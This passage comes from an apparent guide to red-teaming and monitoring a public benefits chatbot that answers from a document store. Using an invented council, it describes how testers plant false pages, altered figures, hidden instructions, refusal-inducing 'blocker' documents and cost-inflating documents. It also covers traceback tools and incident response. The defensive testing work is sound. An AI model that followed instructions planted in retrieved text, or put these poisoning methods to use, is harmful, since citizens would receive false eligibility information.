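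Tests of resource exhaustion are even rarer. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) held a large red-teaming exercise in January 2026, but its rules banned denial-of-service attacks, according to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026). The British company Advai's tests of CheckMate, a volunteer-run fact-checking service on WhatsApp, included attempts to disrupt the service, but the summary in IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) gives no figures for those attempts.

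### Agreeing the rules

CIS, a US non-profit that publishes security advice, recommends including AI in penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in. A contract for an ordinary penetration test may not permit heavy load, though. A host that mistakes a load test for a real attack might suspend the account, and the live service with it. The team should agree the following in writing with the host and any other supplier involved:

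- which systems the testers may attack, and from which network addresses
- the dates, the highest rate of requests and the most that the test may cost
- whether the host's rules allow load tests, and whether other customers share the hardware
- who can stop the test at any hour, and what would make them do so (for example, a test document turning up in the live chatbot).

The staging copy should have the same documents, chunking, embedding model, ranking weights, prompts and guardrails as the live service. It needs its own keys, quota and budget, or a load test could cut off services that the public already uses. It should contain no real conversations.

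Nobody should change the copy of the chatbot being tested during a round of tests, because results from before and after a change come from different systems. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), about a test of Changi Airport's public chatbot, lists mid-test platform upgrades among the difficulties.

### Following a planted document

To test for indirect prompt injection, IMDA advises teams to list the routes by which outside text reaches the model, plant harmless-looking documents that contain instructions, and then ask ordinary questions. The same method works for false facts:

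1. Write a document with a false value that appears nowhere else in the store, such as an income limit of £18,731. An answer that gives this figure almost certainly got it from the planted document.
2. Record the document's fingerprint, write path and planting time in a list outside the store. A visible "TEST" label would spoil the result, because it could change the ranking or alert a reviewer.
3. Submit the document through the real write path. Testers might publish it from an editor's account, put it on a mock council website for the crawler to find, insert it in a copy of the supplier's feed or send it as a user's complaint. They should leave real council websites alone.
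4. Check whether it reaches the index. If it does, ask about its subject in several different wordings and record both the chunks that the search returns and the answers.
5. Wait to see whether anyone notices. The staff who handle alerts should know that a test will happen, but not when.
6. Remove the document, then search the index, cached answers and saved chats for the false value.

The next table gives invented results for 60 false pages on mock council websites. Testers asked five questions about each page that entered the index.

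| Stage | What to measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Planted documents that reach the index | 15 of 60 |
| Retrieval | Questions for which the search returns the planted text | 45 of 75 |
| Adoption | Answers that endorse the false claim when the search has returned it | 27 of 45 |
| Detection | Documents in the index that software or staff flag within ten days | 6 of 15 |
| Removal | Time from the alert until no answer repeats the claim | 1 to 5 hours |

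If $e$ is the share of documents that enter, and $r$ and $g$ are the shares for retrieval and adoption as before, the overall attack success rate is

$$e \times r \times g = 0.25 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.09.$$

The overall figure of 9% depends heavily on whether a page gets into the index. Once a page is in the index, 36% of the answers about its subject repeat the false claim. Detection is also poor. Staff remove a page within hours of an alert, but nobody notices nine of the 15 pages within ten days. Reporting only the average time to remove the pages that were found would hide this problem. In the earlier harm estimate, $d$, the number of days that a false text stays in place, is the time to detection plus the time to removal.

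If the allow-list stops all 60 pages, the later defences go untested. Testers should therefore also put some documents straight into the staging index. IMDA suggests a similar shortcut for cases where the full route is hard to reproduce. The team should report the results of these tests separately, because they don't measure how hard it is to get a document into the index.

### What to plant

| Case | What testers do | What counts as success for the attacker |
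|---|---|---|
| Added false page | Contradict the official guidance, including with a notice that the old rule has ended | The answer endorses the false claim |
| Altered figure | Change each figure in the register once on a genuine page, writing some in words | The false figure reaches the index |
| Blocker document | Cast doubt on whether reliable information about one benefit exists | The chatbot refuses, or replies vaguely to, a question it answered before |
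| Hidden instruction | Tell the model to add a harmless code word, in visible text and in text that only the loader can read | The code word appears in an answer |
| Expensive document | Add a long but harmless task for the model to work through | The question costs at least half as much again as normal |

Real chunking and varied wording are essential because both substantially changed the results in experiments by Hu and colleagues. A planted text might fail with the testers' wording but work with a user's.

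Testers should also repeat each question. In IMDA's red-teaming exercise, identical prompts only sometimes leaked protected data. If a planted page changes the answer one time in five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, and ten runs have an 11% chance of all missing it.

Software can search answers for the code word or the false value, but people should read a sample to exclude answers that mention the false value only to reject it. For blocker documents, a person has to judge whether the reply would have helped the user.

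Some testers should know the defences, because published adaptive attacks have beaten filters that stopped older attacks. These testers need the filter software, its thresholds, the prompts and a private copy of the chatbot to practise on. Ardenshire might give two people ten working days each. The team should record the best attack these testers find and how long it took to find, then try it on twenty new questions to see how reliable it is. The number of failed attempts means little, because the testers are searching for one attack that works.

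### Genuine pages, genuine users and other languages

Testers should also check that each defence lets legitimate material through. Ardenshire's team can run its last 500 genuine page updates through the new checks. The sample should include pages that the checks are likely to flag by mistake, such as those that give last year's rate beside this year's, announce that an old rule has ended, repeat the question in the heading or contain image descriptions for blind users.

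The test of Changi Airport's chatbot included over-refusal as a risk in its own right. Over-refusal means refusing to answer a relevant question when the chatbot has the information to do so. For a benefits service, the test questions should include long and angry messages, poor spelling, and innocent uses of words such as "attack". Some should come from one shared network address, as they would from a library. The ODI, a British data non-profit, is releasing CitizenQuery-UK, a set of test questions about government information. This set could supply some of the general questions, but questions specific to Ardenshire would have to come from its call centre and search logs.

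Test results in English may not hold for other languages. In IMDA's exercise, more than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to extract secrets from simulated applications, in English and in a regional language. Tricks based on how a model splits text into tokens worked in 22% of attempts in English and 53% on average in the regional languages. Appeals to authority or social custom worked more often in English (38% of attempts) than in the regional languages (26%). Testers who tried a successful Vietnamese tactic in other languages, such as Malay, did not get comparable results. The applications used two fairly small open models and the attacks did not involve poisoning, so the exact rates would not carry over to a benefits chatbot.

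Suppose Ardenshire's residents write in English, Polish and Urdu. Testers should write some of the planted pages in Polish and Urdu, and ask about every planted page in all three languages. A false page in Polish might rank above the official English page for a question in Polish. GOV.UK Chat prevents this because its indexing program accepts only English pages. Testers should also check the length limit in each language. Models often need more tokens for the same sentence in Urdu than in English, so a limit of 1,200 tokens may cut off Urdu speakers sooner.

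### Load tests

A load test should mix ordinary questions with expensive ones, so that it catches attacks that increase the work per question and also shows what happens to genuine users. Testers can make a question expensive by making the question, the chat history and the answer all as long as the system allows. If any question at Ardenshire costs more than the 4p limit, the limit is not working.

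In its busiest hour of genuine traffic, Ardenshire spent £50 on anonymous users, enough for about 3,000 ordinary questions, or a little under one a second. The test below starts from that figure. Each phase begins in a new hour so that the hourly allowances are full. Each phase also includes one question from a signed-in user every ten seconds.

| Phase | Anonymous traffic | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
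| Grant opening, 1 hour | 1 ordinary question a second | Everyone gets full answers, at a cost of about £61 for anonymous users |
| Mixed attack, 1 hour | 1 ordinary and 1 expensive question a second, from 100 addresses | Anonymous users get search after about 22 minutes, when spending on them reaches £75; signed-in users keep full answers |
| One busy address, 10 minutes | 5 ordinary questions a second from one address | That address reaches its £7 limit after about 83 seconds; nobody else notices |
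| Supplier failure, 10 minutes | 1 ordinary question a second, while test software makes a fifth of model calls fail | The circuit breaker switches to search, and the software does not resend failed calls |
| Recovery, 30 minutes | 1 ordinary question every three seconds | Waiting times return to normal within five minutes |

The whole test would cost less than £200 in model charges. The team can rehearse more cheaply with a stand-in program that returns fixed text at the model's usual speed, but only the real model will show how the supplier counts usage against the quota.

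A load test can make a service look better than it is. Many load-testing programs wait for an answer before they send the next question, so they send less traffic as the service slows down. The program should send questions at preset, unevenly spaced times, whether or not earlier answers have arrived. The wording of the questions should also vary, or the cache will answer most of them without calling the model.

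The team should record error messages, tokens and cost as well as waiting times, and compare its own running totals with the supplier's. If the supplier's figures arrive an hour late, a spending cap that relies on them will also take effect an hour late.

### How many trials are enough

If an attack succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that it fails in all of $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. To support the claim that the rate is below $p$ with 95% confidence, a team needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

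$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For $p = 1\%$, this gives 299 trials. If the true rate were 1% or more, 299 failures in a row would happen at most one time in twenty. When every trial fails, three divided by the number of trials is a good approximation of the 95% upper bound on the rate.

| Independent trials, with no success | Rate that the result supports with 95% confidence |
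|---|---|
| 30 | Below 9.5% |
| 100 | Below 3% |
| 300 | Below 1% |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% |

Even if none of Knovel's 100 attack documents had got past detection, the result would therefore have supported only an attack success rate below 3%. One success in 300 trials supports a rate below about 1.6%, and showing a rate below 1% would take 473 trials with no more than one success.

Detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts, using the formula with 0.0001 in place of 0.05. IMDA's guide puts the number at roughly 10,000, which would give only 63% confidence.

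Most test collections contain fewer independent trials than prompts. In another test that IMDA describes, the company AIDX expanded 68 questions into 680 attack prompts for a chatbot supplier's products. If all 680 had failed independently, they would support a rate below 0.44%. If the ten versions of each question always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 68 independent trials, and the limit would be 4.3%. The truth is usually in between. When $n$ prompts come in groups of $m$, a rough estimate of the number of independent trials is

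$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group. With $\rho = 0.2$, the 680 prompts count as about 243. A team that sees no successes cannot estimate $\rho$ from its results, so the cautious choice is to count the groups. Repeating a question still helps to find unreliable behaviour, but it does not add independent trials.

The same calculation would put the success rate below about 0.6% for the 508 jailbreak attempts that GDS blocked in its pilots. However, those attempts do not meet the conditions for the calculation, and the figure covers only jailbreaks, not poisoning or resource exhaustion.

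The attempts were not independent, because one person may have tried twenty versions of the same trick. They were also not a random sample of future attacks, because the pilots' users probably included few people with the time or skill to develop a new one. GDS made significant changes between the pilots, so the total combines results for different versions. The later pilot received about a tenth of the questions. If it also received a tenth of the attempts, about 51 were against the newer version, which would support only a rate below 5.7%.

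The total also includes only attempts that GDS identified, and GDS does not explain how it did this. A jailbreak that looked like a normal conversation could be missing from the counts of both attempts and successes. Five such jailbreaks would mean that 508 of 513 attempts failed, rather than 508 of 508, giving a jailbreak success rate of about 1%.

### Pass, fix or stop

IMDA recommends setting thresholds before a test, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the result, and documenting the reasons for any later change. It also recommends "hard gates" for failures that are unacceptable even once. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe answers, so a chatbot could give 80 unsafe answers and still pass. However, a single answer that could mislead citizens on a high-stakes subject requires investigation whatever the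 overall score.

Fixed rules need fewer tests than model answers, which vary. If the crawler is supposed to refuse every PDF, a few varied attempts on each write path will show whether it does, and 300 copies of one PDF would add nothing. For the false council pages in the next table, Ardenshire's team would put 300 different pages directly into the staging index, each about a different question. The person who will accept the remaining risk should agree to the table before testing starts.

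| Test | Pass | Fix and retest | Stop: do not launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures, all 30 in the register | The check holds back every one and alerts its owner within an hour | Any false figure reaches the index | One still gets through after two rounds of fixes |
| PDFs, consultation responses and pages outside the allow-list | None enters the index | Any enters | The team cannot explain how one entered |
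| False council pages about eligibility or money | No false answer to 300 different questions | 1 to 15 false answers | More than 15, or any after two rounds of fixes |
| Hidden instructions, 300 different documents | The model follows none | It follows 1 to 15 | It follows more than 15 |
| Blocker documents | The answer rate for each benefit falls by at most 2 percentage points | It falls by 2 to 10 points for any benefit | It falls by more than 10 points for any benefit |
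| Detection and removal | Staff find and remove at least 80% of planted texts within one working day | They manage 50% to 80% | They manage less than 50% |
| Genuine pages, 500 updates | The checks wrongly hold back at most 5 | They hold back 6 to 25 | They hold back more than 25 |
| Genuine questions, 200 in each language | The chatbot wrongly refuses at most 2 in any language | It refuses 3 to 10 | It refuses more than 10 |
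| Mixed attack | 99% of signed-in users' answers arrive within 30 seconds, and search replaces the chatbot within a minute of the cap | Answers or the switch to search come later | The service goes down, or spending passes the cap by more than 10% |

After each fix, testers should repeat the failed cases and add new ones that the developers have not seen, because a filter can block the old examples but still miss other versions of the attack. They should also rerun the tests that passed. IMDA warns that changing a prompt to correct one kind of failure can cause another.

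Suppose the register check holds back 29 of the 30 altered figures in Ardenshire's first round. It misses the helpline number, which a tester has split across two table cells. The team corrects the extraction software and repeats all 30 changes, hiding them in new ways. The team then reruns the 500 genuine updates, because a check that recognises more numbers may also hold back more correct pages.

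## Monitoring and incident response after launch

Ardenshire's pre-launch tests covered one set of documents, one model and the attacks its testers knew about. After launch, editors update pages every day, the supplier may replace the model with one that is easier to mislead, and attackers can try methods that nobody had published when testing ended. Few public bodies seem ready for this. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre found that few of the organisations it surveyed had any monitoring designed for AI (NCSC-IE, *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment*, 2026). There is also no settled method to follow. NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), based on three workshops and a literature review, includes repeated calls for more guidance on how to monitor AI after release.

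The Government Digital Service monitors GOV.UK Chat automatically and flags possible safety and quality problems for human review. To detect poisoning and resource exhaustion, an operator also needs a record of each answer's sources and the resources used to produce it.

### What to record for each answer

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a design for tracing bad answers that logs the ranked search results, the chunks that went into the prompt, the full prompt and the answer. Staff can use these logs to rerun the question exactly as the model received it. The operator should also log the versions of the model, the instructions and the ranking weights, because a newer model may answer the same prompt differently.

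| Record | What a change may reveal | Innocent cause to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks retrieved, with their ranks | A new page suddenly appears in the top-k for many questions | A new scheme has opened |
| Version and approval record of each chunk | Text has changed with no authorised edit behind it | The approval record arrived late |
| Versions of the model, instructions and ranking weights | An answer has changed although its chunks have not | A planned update |
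| Refusals and vague replies, by topic | A blocker document | People are asking about something the guidance does not cover |
| Tokens read, reasoning tokens and answer tokens | Reasoning is growing faster than traffic | Harder questions, or a changed setting |
| Time taken by each step | An attack on one step, such as a guardrail | A slow supplier |
| Cost, by session and network address | A few sessions are using much of the budget | An adviser is helping many people |

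A new page that dominates retrieval is most suspicious if it replaces official guidance in the results for questions people were already asking, because a genuine new scheme usually prompts new questions. This check will miss a false page written for one rarely asked question.

The normal refusal rate for each topic matters more than the overall rate. Suppose people ask 100 questions a day about one benefit and the chatbot normally leaves 12 unanswered. That number would rarely exceed 22 by chance. A document that blocks a quarter of the other 88 answers would raise it to 34, and staff could spot the increase the same day. With ten questions a day, they would need about a week of data.

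A rise in refusals can also come from an attack that was meant to change answers. When Cui and Liu tested five kinds of poisoning attack, GPT-5 mini declined to answer 88% to 97% of the questions, although it might have declined some of them without the poisoning. With a cautious model, false facts in the retrieval store may look like an outage on one topic.

Staff should track reasoning and cost per question, because totals rise whenever the service is busy. At Ardenshire's prices, 400 ordinary questions cost about £7. If the next 400 cost £14, something has made each question more expensive. (Ardenshire has switched reasoning off, so any reasoning tokens at all would mean that someone had changed a setting.)

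### Canary questions

A canary question has a known correct answer, and software asks it regularly to detect unwanted changes. The difficulty is coverage. If a service covers 20,000 topics and the team picks 500 of them at random, an attack on one topic has only a 2.5% chance of hitting a topic on the list:

$$\frac{500}{20{,}000} = 0.025.$$

Asking the same 500 questions every hour does not raise the chance of including the attacked topic. Drawing a new 500 each day gives a 53% chance of including it at least once in 30 days, which is still too slow for a grant that is open for ten days.

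The team should therefore choose topics by harm and traffic, starting with its register of high-harm figures. These topics should also cover many of a fraudster's likely targets. The team should keep the list private and change part of it at random, because an attacker who knows the list can pick a topic that is not on it.

Ardenshire has 30 figures in its register. Asking the chatbot about each in three wordings costs £1.52, or about £9 a day if the software runs a round every four hours. In the pre-launch test, 36% of answers repeated a false claim once it was in the index. At that rate, if the answers were independent, three wordings would have a 74% chance of exposing the claim in the first round and a 93% chance by the second. The real chances are probably lower because the answers are not independent.

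Canary questions should take the same route as the public's questions but skip the cache. Otherwise, the software may keep checking a stored answer. The expected answers come from the register, so they change on the day a new rate takes effect.

A check that runs only the search, without a language model, uses less computing and can cover all 20,000 topics. The team can store one typical question per topic, run the searches each night and compare the results with the previous night's. The comparison shows for which topics the search now returns different text, but not whether that text is false, so a person or a program still has to sort the changes.

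### Too many alerts

GDS says that GOV.UK Chat's index changes daily but does not say by how much. If 1% of its 700,000 chunks change each day, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of those 7,000 chunks raises 70 false alarms a day, or 2,100 in a 30-day month. If the detector also catches one real attack that month, staff have to find it among the 2,100 false alarms.

Reviewing the alerts at five minutes each would take almost six hours a day. A reviewer who has dismissed 2,000 false alerts may well dismiss the real one too. For half the alerts to be genuine, the detector would have to wrongly flag only one in every 210,000 changed chunks.

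The most effective remedy is to check fewer changes. If only 350 of the 7,000 chunks affect a figure in the register or appear in the top-k for a high-harm question, staff can check just those 350. They can also require two different signals before an alert, such as a missing approval record and a failed canary question.

| What raises an alert | Chunks checked each day | False-alarm rate | False alarms in 30 days |
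|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, any changed chunk | 7,000 | 1% | 2,100 |
| One signal, high-harm chunks only | 350 | 1% | 105 |
| Two signals, high-harm chunks only | 350 | 0.01% | About 1 |

The last row assumes the two signals err independently, but two filters that both look for odd wording would often flag the same harmless page. Requiring both signals also misses more attacks. If each signal catches 90% of attacks, about 81% will trigger both. A missing approval record or a changed figure in the register should therefore raise an alert on its own, since each is serious and should be rare.

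Grouping helps as well. If an editor updates one rate on 40 pages, staff should get one alert with 40 pages attached.

Better detectors may not solve the problem soon. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 56 papers on defences and found only four that mainly protect or repair the document store. Fluent planted text gets past filters for odd wording, so the survey recommends checking where a text came from, how it behaves across many questions and whether it causes the answer.

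### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Two of those four papers describe traceback, which means finding the document responsible for a bad answer. RAGForensics, from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, starts when a user reports a wrong answer:

1. The system searches the store again with the user's question and takes the top five texts.
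2. A language model reads each text and judges whether it pushes towards the reported answer, whether or not that answer is true.
3. The system removes the texts that do and searches again.
4. It stops when it has found five texts that do not push towards the answer.
5. It asks the chatbot the question once more. If the wrong answer remains, the cause was probably the model and not the store.

In tests with three attacks on three datasets, RAGForensics classified at least 97.4% of texts correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of genuine texts and missed at most 3.2% of planted ones.

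It does much worse when the attacker wants the chatbot to refuse. It missed 54% to 87% of the planted texts in four such attacks on two datasets (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025, *Who Taught the Lie?*). Instructions in those texts misled the model judging them.

The same paper presents a replacement, RAGOrigin, which relies less on a model's opinion. It takes texts in order of their similarity to the question, feeds them to the model in batches and stops widening the search once half the batches no longer produce the wrong answer. It then scores each text $u$ as

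$$\text{score}(u) = \frac{z_1(u) + z_2(u) + z_3(u)}{3}.$$

Here $z_1$ is the similarity of the text's embedding to the question's, $z_2$ is how well a small model can predict the question from the text, and $z_3$ is how likely the wrong answer is, given the text. All three are on a common scale. Software splits the texts into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and treats the high-scoring group as planted. In the main tests, this wrongly flagged at most 3% of genuine texts and missed almost no planted ones. Each trace took about two seconds on a powerful server.

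These results need careful interpretation on a government site. Splitting the scores into two groups always produces a high group, even if nobody has planted anything. To rule out innocent errors, Zhang and colleagues ask the model the question without any documents and see whether it makes the same mistake. This check would not rule out an outdated official page, because the error comes from the page and not from the model's training. RAGOrigin might then correctly identify the page as the source of the error but wrongly treat it as an attack.

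Both methods also assume that users report honestly. An attacker could get a genuine page removed by reporting a true answer as false. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person check each result. No tool of this kind should be able to delete official guidance by itself.

When the error is one altered figure, staff need to know which words caused it. RAGCharacter, from Cui and Liu, hides one retrieved chunk at a time and runs the question again. When hiding a chunk makes the bad answer disappear, it repeats the process with sentences and then phrases. On a score where 1 means a perfect match with the planted words, it averaged 0.86 to 0.98 on one dataset and 0.69 to 0.96 on a noisier one. The tests included only answers that matched a false claim in the retrieved text, so they provide little evidence of how well it handles vague replies.

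Other tools look at which parts of the prompt an answer depends on. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) lists ContextCite and AttnTrace. AttnTrace reduces the computation needed by using the model's attention, an internal signal that commercial hosts do not normally share. In the RAGOrigin tests, ContextCite missed 24% to 36% of planted texts.

Ardenshire may not need traceback software for a single complaint. If the log shows which five chunks the model was given, an expert can read them in a few minutes. The software becomes worthwhile when there are hundreds of complaints or when the attacker has planted many texts.

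### Responding to a poisoned document

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, publishes ready-made response plans. Its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2026) includes one for RAG poisoning. Each plan covers detection, triage, containment and recovery, according to the group's *Defending AI Systems*. An operator still has to adapt a plan to its own retrieval store and users.

Suppose that a canary question fails in Ardenshire on 7 January, two days after applications for the hardship grant open. The chatbot has told students that they cannot apply. The log leads to a council page that got past the entry controls on 2 January. The team then takes these steps:

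1. **Freeze indexing.** Staff pause the indexing program but keep the updates that are waiting, because discarding them would leave old guidance in place. Questions about students and the grant go to ordinary search and the helpline.
2. **Preserve the document, then remove it.** They save the text, its embedding, its write path and the related logs outside the store, then delete its chunks from the index.
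3. **Restore a clean index.** If they cannot tell how many texts the attacker added, they return to the copy from 1 January, before the attack began. They then add later updates from trusted sources and leave out the council's website.
4. **Clear cached answers.** They also close or mark affected chats, because a chatbot that reads earlier messages may repeat its own false answer.
5. **Find who received it.** They search the log for every answer that used the false chunk. It lists 600 answers, of which 360 repeated the claim.
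6. **Correct it.** They tell the people affected and publish a notice for everyone else.
7. **Close the write path.** Indexing of the council's website restarts only after the council has removed the page and fixed the weakness that let the attacker in.

Step 3 requires copies of the index made before anyone suspected an attack. GOV.UK Chat's index is 36.9 GB, so 30 daily copies would need about 1.1 TB, a modest amount of storage. Restoring an old copy can bring back old rates, so staff should check it against the register before the public can use it. If the attack altered an official page, staff must correct the page first, or the next update will put the false text back in the index.

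Notifying people is harder. If 140 of the 360 people had signed in, the agency can message them through the app, but the other 220 left no contact details. To reach them, the agency can put a notice in the chatbot and on the grant page, and brief the helpline, libraries and advice charities. It should also decide whether to accept late applications, since a correction on 15 January would not help a student who missed the deadline the day before.

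An alert about a false answer could expose the user if it appears on a locked phone and mentions a question about debt or a violent partner. It is safer to say only that an earlier answer was wrong and ask the person to open the app. The Government Digital Service's transparency record for GOV.UK Chat describes no procedure for restoring an earlier index or for telling users about a false answer.

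### Responding to exhaustion

During an exhaustion attack, staff need to find the source of the extra cost within minutes. They can sort the last hour's sessions by cost and check whether the expensive answers used the same retrieved chunk.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A few sessions account for most of the extra cost | Someone is sending expensive questions | Limit or suspend those sessions |
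| Many unrelated sessions are expensive and share a chunk | A planted document | Remove the chunk and follow the steps for poisoning |
| Many sessions, each at a normal cost | A flood, or real demand | Apply the staged limits |
| Cost per question rises everywhere, with no shared chunk | Automatic retries, a new model or a changed setting | Reverse the change |

Staff should check a sample of questions before they suspend anyone, because an adviser in a shelter may look like an attacker. If staff cannot tell a flood from real demand, the staged limits are safer than suspension because they apply equally to both.

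Search and the helpline must stay open throughout. The call centre needs a warning before the chatbot switches over, and ideally a page of answers to the most common questions. Afterwards, the team should gradually return traffic to the chatbot and count the people it turned away. If the chatbot was down for two of the ten days when people could apply for the grant, the agency faces the same decision about late applications.

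### How long to keep the logs

GOV.UK Chat keeps questions, answers and details of each model response for 12 months. GDS encrypts these records and gives access only to authorised members of its AI team. Investigators can use the records to examine an attack that nobody noticed for months. A person who acted on a false deadline may discover the error only when the agency rejects their claim, and many claims are made once a year.

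The recorded questions and answers can contain sensitive personal details, because GOV.UK Chat's pattern-matching check for personal data does not recognise a name, an illness or an account of an eviction. The Government Digital Service also analyses these records in Google's BigQuery, so any deletion has to cover the copies there.

Keeping everything for a year is simple, but the different uses need different records. Ardenshire could divide its logs like this:

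| Record | Main use | Keep for |
|---|---|---|
| Text of questions and answers | Replaying a bad answer | 90 days |
| Chunks and versions behind each answer, under an answer number | Finding affected answers | 12 months |
| List that links answer numbers to accounts | Notifying people | 12 months, stored separately; two people must approve each use |
| Daily totals of tokens, time, cost and refusals by topic | Knowing what is normal | 3 years |

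The second record is still sensitive without the question. If an answer drew on guidance for victims of domestic abuse, the retrieved chunk reveals nearly as much as the question did, so the link to accounts needs its own storage and permissions.

The shorter limit on text also has a drawback. If the team discovers a false page after six months, it can still find everyone whose answer drew on the page, but it can no longer see which answers repeated the error. In the January example, it would have to write to the signed-in users among all 600 recipients instead of only those among the 360. If the team discovers an attack before the text is deleted, it can copy the affected records into a separate incident file and keep them until the last appeal is over.

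## Deciding whether to launch

Suppose Ardenshire's benefits agency has to decide on 14 December 2026 whether to open its chatbot to the public. Applications for the hardship grant start three weeks later. The official who signs the decision has test results, a list of limits and a monitoring plan, and needs to know whether they justify a launch.

An assurance case can help a team decide whether to launch. It is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The claims must be specific enough for a test to disprove them, such as "staff remove a planted text within one working day" rather than "the chatbot is secure". The case should also name the versions of the model, instructions and indexing rules that the team tested, because the evidence applies only to those.

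### A claim that fails

In a first draft, Ardenshire's supplier claims that attackers cannot make the chatbot give people wrong answers, citing a test in which the guardrails blocked all 600 jailbreak attempts.

None of the 600 attempts involved a changed document, so neither this test nor a larger one of the same kind would provide evidence about poisoning.

The official should reject the claim but use the evidence to support a narrower one. If the attempts were independent, 600 failed jailbreaks support the conclusion that similar jailbreaks succeed less than 0.5% of the time. Testing the broader claim about wrong answers requires planted documents.

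### A short assurance case

These invented results come from tests that Ardenshire's team ran after fixing the problems it found earlier.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions | Doubt left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer integrity: false pages on outside websites change fewer than 1% of answers about eligibility or money, and no false figure for an item in the register reaches the index | None of 300 false pages in the staging index changed an answer; the register check held back all 30 altered figures | The register is correct; the chatbot takes these answers only from official guidance | Someone could change a word instead of a figure on a genuine page |
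| Availability: in an attack like the one tested, signed-in users get answers within 30 seconds and everyone else gets at least search and a phone number | In an hour-long test, 99% of signed-in users' answers arrived within 24 seconds, and search took over 40 seconds after the cap | The supplier's quota holds in January; the helpline has enough staff | A long attack could use up the month's budget |
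| Detection: staff find and remove at least 80% of planted texts within one working day | They managed 17 of 20 | Someone on duty reads every alert | The sample is small, and attackers work at weekends |
| Recovery: within four hours of an alert, no answer repeats the false text, and staff know which answers used it | Two rehearsals took two and three hours | A clean copy of the index exists from before the attack | The agency cannot contact anonymous users |

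The integrity claim has a serious gap because Ardenshire's second approver checks only new pages and edits that affect a registered figure. If an intruder changes "full-time students can apply" to "full-time students cannot apply", no figure changes and nobody has to approve the edit. The team can close this gap by requiring approval for every edit to the few dozen pages that explain who qualifies.

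On availability, the agency has raised January's model budget from £6,000 to £8,000, which covers the expected cost of genuine use, about £7,750. If an attack pushed spending to the daily limit of £590 on all ten days of the grant, the money would run out on 23 January. Applications would have closed by then, so the official might accept this risk or set aside another £1,500.

The detection result meets the team's pass mark, but with 20 trials the true rate could be between about 62% and 97%. Detection in 14 out of 14 trials would have been stronger evidence that the rate is above 80%. "One working day" means that a false page planted on the evening of Friday 8 January could stay until Monday, which is nearly a third of the application period. The agency needs staff on duty that weekend.

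More testing will not remove the doubt about recovery, so the agency should settle its policy on late applications before launch.

Someone outside the team should also read the case. For some AI systems, the memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) requires US federal agencies to use an independent internal reviewer who took no part in development. The reviewer's comments go to the person who signs to accept the risk.

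### The rules in December 2026

Most of the rules below require testing, and three also require monitoring, but a team could meet many of them on paper without planting a false document.

| Rule | Force | Names poisoning? | Names resource exhaustion? | Requires testing or monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law; security duties below apply to high-risk systems | Yes, of training data and model components | No | Both, for high-risk systems |
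| UK Secure by Design policy | Mandatory policy for central government | No | No | Both |
| US memo on high-impact AI | Mandatory policy for federal agencies | Not in its minimum practices | Not in its minimum practices | Both, for high-impact uses |
| UK AI cyber security code | Voluntary | Yes | No, but its guide does | Testing and logging; it only recommends analysing the logs |
| ETSI standard | Voluntary unless a contract or law requires it | Yes, of training data | No | Testing and logging; it only recommends analysing the logs |
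| NIST's AI control overlays | Unfinished guidance | No chatbot draft yet | No chatbot draft yet | No chatbot draft yet |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts to alter their outputs. High-risk uses include assessing people's eligibility for public benefits on behalf of a public authority. A chatbot that only explains the rules for benefits is probably not high-risk, but one that asks about a person's income and household and then tells a caseworker whether that person qualifies probably is. Both must tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

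The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but the European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025. A team building an eligibility tool should therefore take the date from the current consolidated text.

The UK Government's *Secure by Design Policy* requires threat modelling, tests of security controls before deployment, and monitoring afterwards. It applies to new central government services and significant changes to existing ones, and other public bodies may adopt it. The Government Security Group's *Implementing Secure by Design* still described the policy as mandatory in November 2025. Departments show compliance through a self-assessment, so a high score gives little assurance if the threat model omits the chatbot's document store.

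DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, but data protection law applies to any service that handles personal data. The code became the basis for a European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it.

The standard tells teams to consider data poisoning but defines it as malicious data in training datasets. GDS does not train the model behind GOV.UK Chat. A team in the same position could mark poisoning "not applicable" and never consider a false page in its document store. The standard also mentions indirect prompt injection, which does not cover a page that merely gives the wrong deadline.

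Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, a guide to the British code, is more helpful on resource exhaustion. It lists denial of service against models among the common threats and uses a local council's planning chatbot as an example.

**United States.** The memo from Vought, director of the White House budget office (OMB), binds federal agencies but gives the public no rights. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, someone's access to critical government services. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, monitor their performance and security, and stop using any that do not comply. OMB's list of memos showed no replacement by late June 2026.

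An information chatbot probably falls outside the definition if officials make every decision without it. The federal personnel office thinks even AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the definition, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists warns of fragmented governance and uneven protection across agencies.

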